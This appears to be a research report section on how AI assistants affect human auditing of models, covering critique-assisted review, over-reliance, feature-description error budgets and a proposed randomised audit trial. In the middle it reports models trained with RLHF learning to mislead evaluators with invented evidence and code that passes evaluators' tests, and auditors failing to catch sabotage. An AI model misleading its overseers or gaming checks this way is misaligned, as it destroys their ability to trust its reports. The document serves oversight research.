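The closest controlled evidence comes from people who review a model's work with another model's help. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to find as many flaws as they could in summaries of long passages. In half of the reviews, the reviewer also received eight critiques from a model and could accept, edit or ignore them. Some of the summaries were written by people who deliberately included a subtle flaw.

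Reviewers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without. Each figure has a standard error of about five percentage points, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The person who wrote each misleading summary also judged the reviewers' own critiques, and considered 71% of those written with assistance valid, compared with 73% of those written without it.

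Reviewers wrote more critiques with the assistant, and the share that were valid hardly changed. The number of valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, which implies that the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.2 to 0.4. Reviews took about as long with the assistant as without it, so the benefit was a more thorough review.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) studied a harder task, reviewing code written by ChatGPT. The reviewers were contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python, and a typical review took about 50 minutes. In the assisted condition, the review form already contained comments from CriticGPT, a model trained to criticise code. Reviewers often deleted some of these comments but less often added their own.

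Reviewers assisted by CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive critiques than unassisted reviewers, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT alone. They reported fewer invented or trivial bugs than CriticGPT alone, though more than unassisted reviewers. They mainly filtered the model's suggestions, which helps catch false findings but does little to find bugs the model missed.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on answers that a person had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second person who saw the critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer had a serious problem. Without critiques, a second person rated answers from the flawless group similarly badly 6% of the time. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised, and the critique may have persuaded some reviewers of a problem that wasn't there. Still, the result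 suggests that a model can help people choose which approved work to check again.

### When the assistant is wrong

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, studied how people respond to good and bad advice from an AI. They noticed that in earlier experiments, explanations had improved people's accuracy only when the AI alone was more accurate than both the people and the human-AI team, so people would have done better by always accepting the AI's answer. The study therefore used questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, and tested 1,626 people on beer reviews, book reviews and logic problems from a law school admission test.

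On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, the AI 84%, and people who saw the AI's answer and its confidence 89%. Adding an explanation made no significant difference (88%). Across the tasks, explanations generally made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. On the beer reviews and logic problems, explaining the AI's chosen answer lowered people's accuracy when that answer was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, possibly because the AI's mistakes there were easy to spot.

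Whether an explanation helps may depend on how hard it is to check. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's output was much easier than doing the task alone. A flagged transcript with a link to the decisive passage probably meets this condition. An activation oracle's explanation of its answer probably doesn't, because the auditor can't read the activation.

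*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared ten forms of assistance for people checking whether sentences written by Google's Gemini are true. Its AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, while people averaged 75.1%. However, on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people's majority vote was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Leaving only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

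The researchers then gave people different parts of the fact-checker's output for the difficult sentences. Verdicts, explanations and confidence scores led people to rely too much on the AI. Showing only search results and selected quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. With this assistance, overall accuracy reached 91.3%, which implies people were right on about 85% of the difficult sentences.

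For transcripts, this suggests showing the auditor the relevant passages before the assistant's verdict, or without it. But as people gained practice, the quotations stopped helping and the verdicts and explanations became harmful. A trial that tests only beginners might therefore overstate how much an assistant would help an experienced auditor.

Warning auditors that the assistant can be wrong may not be enough to keep them accurate. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues told evaluators that a model was right most of the time but not always. The assistance methods they tested gave no overall advantage, although in one study, showing arguments for both answers improved accuracy on questions where the model was wrong. They also reanalysed earlier, more positive results and found that the evaluators in those studies had probably benefited from knowledge that the models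 lacked. Auditors will have less of this advantage as models improve, so Recchia and colleagues recommend comparing any method with simply accepting the model's answer.

### Assistants that learn to be convincing

All these studies treat the assistant's mistakes as fixed, but training can make mistakes harder to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people are predicted to approve. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage or ten minutes to judge a short program. The table shows how often they accepted a wrong output.

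| Task and source of the training reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, predicted human judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests like those people write | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy. The models learned to support wrong answers with invented or selectively quoted evidence, and to write incorrect programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. Evaluators put in at least as much effort on the trained models' output. They used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so measuring only time would not have revealed the problem.

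This is a reason not to train an audit assistant on whether auditors like its reports. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correctness instead, the wrong outputs misled people far less often. An explainer trained to predict activations has a similar reward, because the reward doesn't depend on whether people find its descriptions convincing. Wen and colleagues' models had only about seven billion parameters, and the evaluators worked under short time limits, so the figures may not apply to a long audit with a modern assistant.

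### What the timed studies show

An AI assistant can make human review faster and more accurate. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes people who check whether debt cases meet the legal requirements for a court to rule without hearing from the defendant. An assistant with citations raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut review time by more than 25%. This is the closest result to what an auditor would hope for, but the reviewers had a fixed list of requirements and documents to check them against, while an auditor often doesn't know what to look for.

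*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer. It also describes an experiment in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

Some tools display transcripts without adding claims that the reader has to trust. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) presents VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's recorded actions as a diagram, with failed actions in red. The user can select an action to see the matching record, hover over it to see its inputs and results, and filter the steps by running time or token use. For part of the work of reading transcripts, auditors may need a better display like this rather than an AI summary, although they still have to judge what the actions mean.

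Other studies from 2025 and 2026 come close to auditing but measure something else:

- *AgentStepper* (2026) tested a tool for stepping through an agent's run. Three of the five people who used it found a bug in one agent, compared with one person in the control group. Groups this small can't show how large the benefit is.
- *Insights Generator* (2026) gave experts AI-written reports on agent transcripts and up to an hour and a half to improve the agent. The outcome was how well the agent then performed.
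- *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) had people explore a classifier's SAE features for 30 minutes, with no known answer to find.
- *CLEAR* (2025) asked 12 users of an error-analysis tool whether it saved them time, but did not time them.

In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), people with AI assistance performed 104 audits of up to 90 minutes each. They did little better than chance at catching sabotage (an AUROC of 0.59), but nobody worked without assistance for comparison.

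As of late 2026, no published study appears to have timed people auditing a model with and without an AI assistant's feature descriptions, activation readings or transcript summaries. Evidence from related tasks makes it plausible that this help would speed up audits, but nobody knows by how much, or how many more wrong conclusions auditors would reach.

### A time budget for 10,000 features

Suppose an auditor wants descriptions of 10,000 features. At ten minutes each, writing them would take 1,667 hours. If an AI assistant writes them instead, the auditor could read them all in 56 hours, at 20 seconds each, and spend another 83 hours describing a random 500 of the features from scratch as a check. The total is 139 hours, one twelfth of the original time.

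The time saved depends on how quickly the auditor works. The expert in the study by Choi and colleagues needed only 3.6 minutes per neuron. At that speed, describing every feature would take 600 hours and the assisted version would take 86 hours, so the assistant would cut the time by a factor of seven.

Now suppose 20% of the assistant's descriptions are wrong. The recheck finds about 100 errors, but about 1,900 remain among the 9,500 descriptions that the auditor only read, because twenty seconds is enough to understand a description but not to test it. The recheck gives a fairly good estimate of the error rate (between about 17% and 24%), but it doesn't show which of the other descriptions are wrong.

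What these errors cost depends on what the auditor does with the descriptions. Suppose five features matter to the audit and none is among the 500. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five descriptions are right is

$$0.8^5 \approx 33\%$$

The chance that at least one of the five descriptions is right is $1 - 0.2^5$, or more than 99.9%. An auditor who only wants to know where to look can therefore tolerate many errors, because one correct description is enough to start an investigation. Once the auditor knows which five features to check, checking them all by hand takes less than an hour.

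Wrong descriptions matter much more when an auditor claims that a feature is absent. If the auditor searches the catalogue for features related to deception and finds none, the search may have missed one whose description is wrong. If the model has one feature related to deception, even a perfect search of the descriptions would miss it about 20% of the time. Rechecking the features the search returned can't reduce this risk, because the missed feature isn't among them.

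The errors are also unlikely to be independent. An explainer that tends to name broad topics might misdescribe all five related features for the same reason. In the extreme case, where the five descriptions are either all right or all wrong, the chance that at least one is right is 80%, compared with over 99.9% if the errors were independent. Shared errors therefore make the catalogue less reliable for deciding where to look, although they raise the chance that all five descriptions are right.

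An auditor who wants to stop rechecking a certain kind of description needs evidence that errors are rare. *Counting the Bandages* gives a rule of thumb that an auditor can show the error rate is below $q$ by checking about $3/q$ cases and finding no errors. For a limit of 1%, the auditor would need to check 300 descriptions without finding an error, which takes 50 hours at ten minutes each.

The person who rechecks an item should not see the assistant's answer first. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, used a similar check on a model that had screened papers for relevance. An engineer judged 322 records without seeing the model's decisions and considered 53 relevant. The model had excluded two of those 53, a miss rate of 3.8%, but with so few relevant records, the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 13%.

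Transcripts can take much longer to check than features. *TRAIL* (2025) reports that experts needed 30 to 40 minutes to annotate the errors in one agent transcript. The earlier example allowed four minutes for each of 5,075 flagged transcripts, or 338 hours in all. At 35 minutes each, the same list would take 2,960 hours. Checking one flagged passage is probably faster than annotating a whole transcript, but an auditor should time a few dozen checks before using either figure to plan.

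### A trial that would answer the question

A trial could use the procedures of existing auditing games but make the auditor's access to the assistant random:

1. Prepare 20 target models that the auditors haven't seen. Ten have a planted behaviour, in some cases one that appears only in unusual situations. The other ten receive similar training on harmless data.
2. Let experienced auditors practise with the assistant until their results stop improving.
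3. For each audit, randomly decide whether the auditor gets the assistant's report. Everyone can talk to the target and search its transcripts. Each auditor works under both conditions but never sees the same model twice.
4. In one fifth of the assisted audits, secretly replace the report with a wrong one. Some wrong reports describe a behaviour that the model doesn't have, and others leave out the planted one. Tell the auditors that reports are usually but not always right.
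5. Stop every audit after 90 minutes. Record the auditor's conclusion and confidence at 30, 60 and 90 minutes, with "undecided" as an option.
6. Have graders who don't know whether the auditor had the assistant compare each conclusion with the right answer.

The main results would be the time to a correct conclusion and the share of wrong conclusions at each point. The researchers should also record how often the assistant is right by itself, as Recchia and colleagues recommend. If people with the assistant do no better than the assistant alone, their review takes time without improving accuracy.

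The altered reports need a separate analysis because the researchers choose how many to include. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), a study of people reporting illegal online content, likewise analyses cases with correct AI assistance separately. Suppose auditors are right in a share $a_0$ of audits without the assistant, $a_r$ with a right report and $a_w$ with a wrong one. If a share $e$ of the assistant's reports are wrong in real use, auditors with the assistant are right in a share

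$$A = (1 - e)\,a_r + e\,a_w$$

of audits. This is higher than $a_0$ only if

$$e < \frac{a_r - a_0}{a_r - a_w}$$

For example, if auditors are right 70% of the time alone, 90% with a right report and 40% with a wrong one, the assistant improves accuracy as long as fewer than 40% of its reports are wrong. If a wrong report lowers accuracy to 20%, the limit falls to 29%. A developer could apply these results to a later assistant with a different error rate if its mistakes were no more convincing.

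To measure how often the assistant changes a correct judgement, the researchers need to know what the auditor thought before seeing its advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes separating automation bias from other errors by counting the cases in which a person is initially right and then adopts the system's wrong answer. However, asking people to decide before they see the advice also makes them less likely to over-rely on it, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*. The researchers could ask for a first verdict in a random half of the assisted audits, which would also show whether auditors should do this routinely.

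Showing that the audit stays accurate would require far more audits than showing that it gets faster. If audit times vary by a factor of about 1.8 in either direction, roughly 70 audits per condition would be enough to detect a 25% saving. If auditors are right 80% of the time under both conditions, the trial would need about 200 audits per condition to rule out a loss of more than ten percentage points in accuracy, and about 790 to rule out a loss of more than five. At 90 minutes per audit, the larger trial would take nearly 2,400 hours of auditors' time. These figures assume that all audits are independent and that the trial has the usual 80% chance of reaching a clear result. A trial with 70 audits per condition might therefore find a clear saving in time and no significant change in accuracy, even if the assistant had made the audits considerably less accurate.

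Even a large trial would leave some doubt about whether its results apply to real audits. Half of its models have a planted behaviour, so auditors would expect to find something and might search harder than they would in routine work. *Counting the Bandages* warns that tests with planted defects can overstate how many defects a reviewer catches. The researchers could reduce this problem by including some behaviours that nobody planted. Karvonen and colleagues have already collected such behaviours and measured their causes by editing the prompt, so a grader could still check the auditors' answers against a known one.
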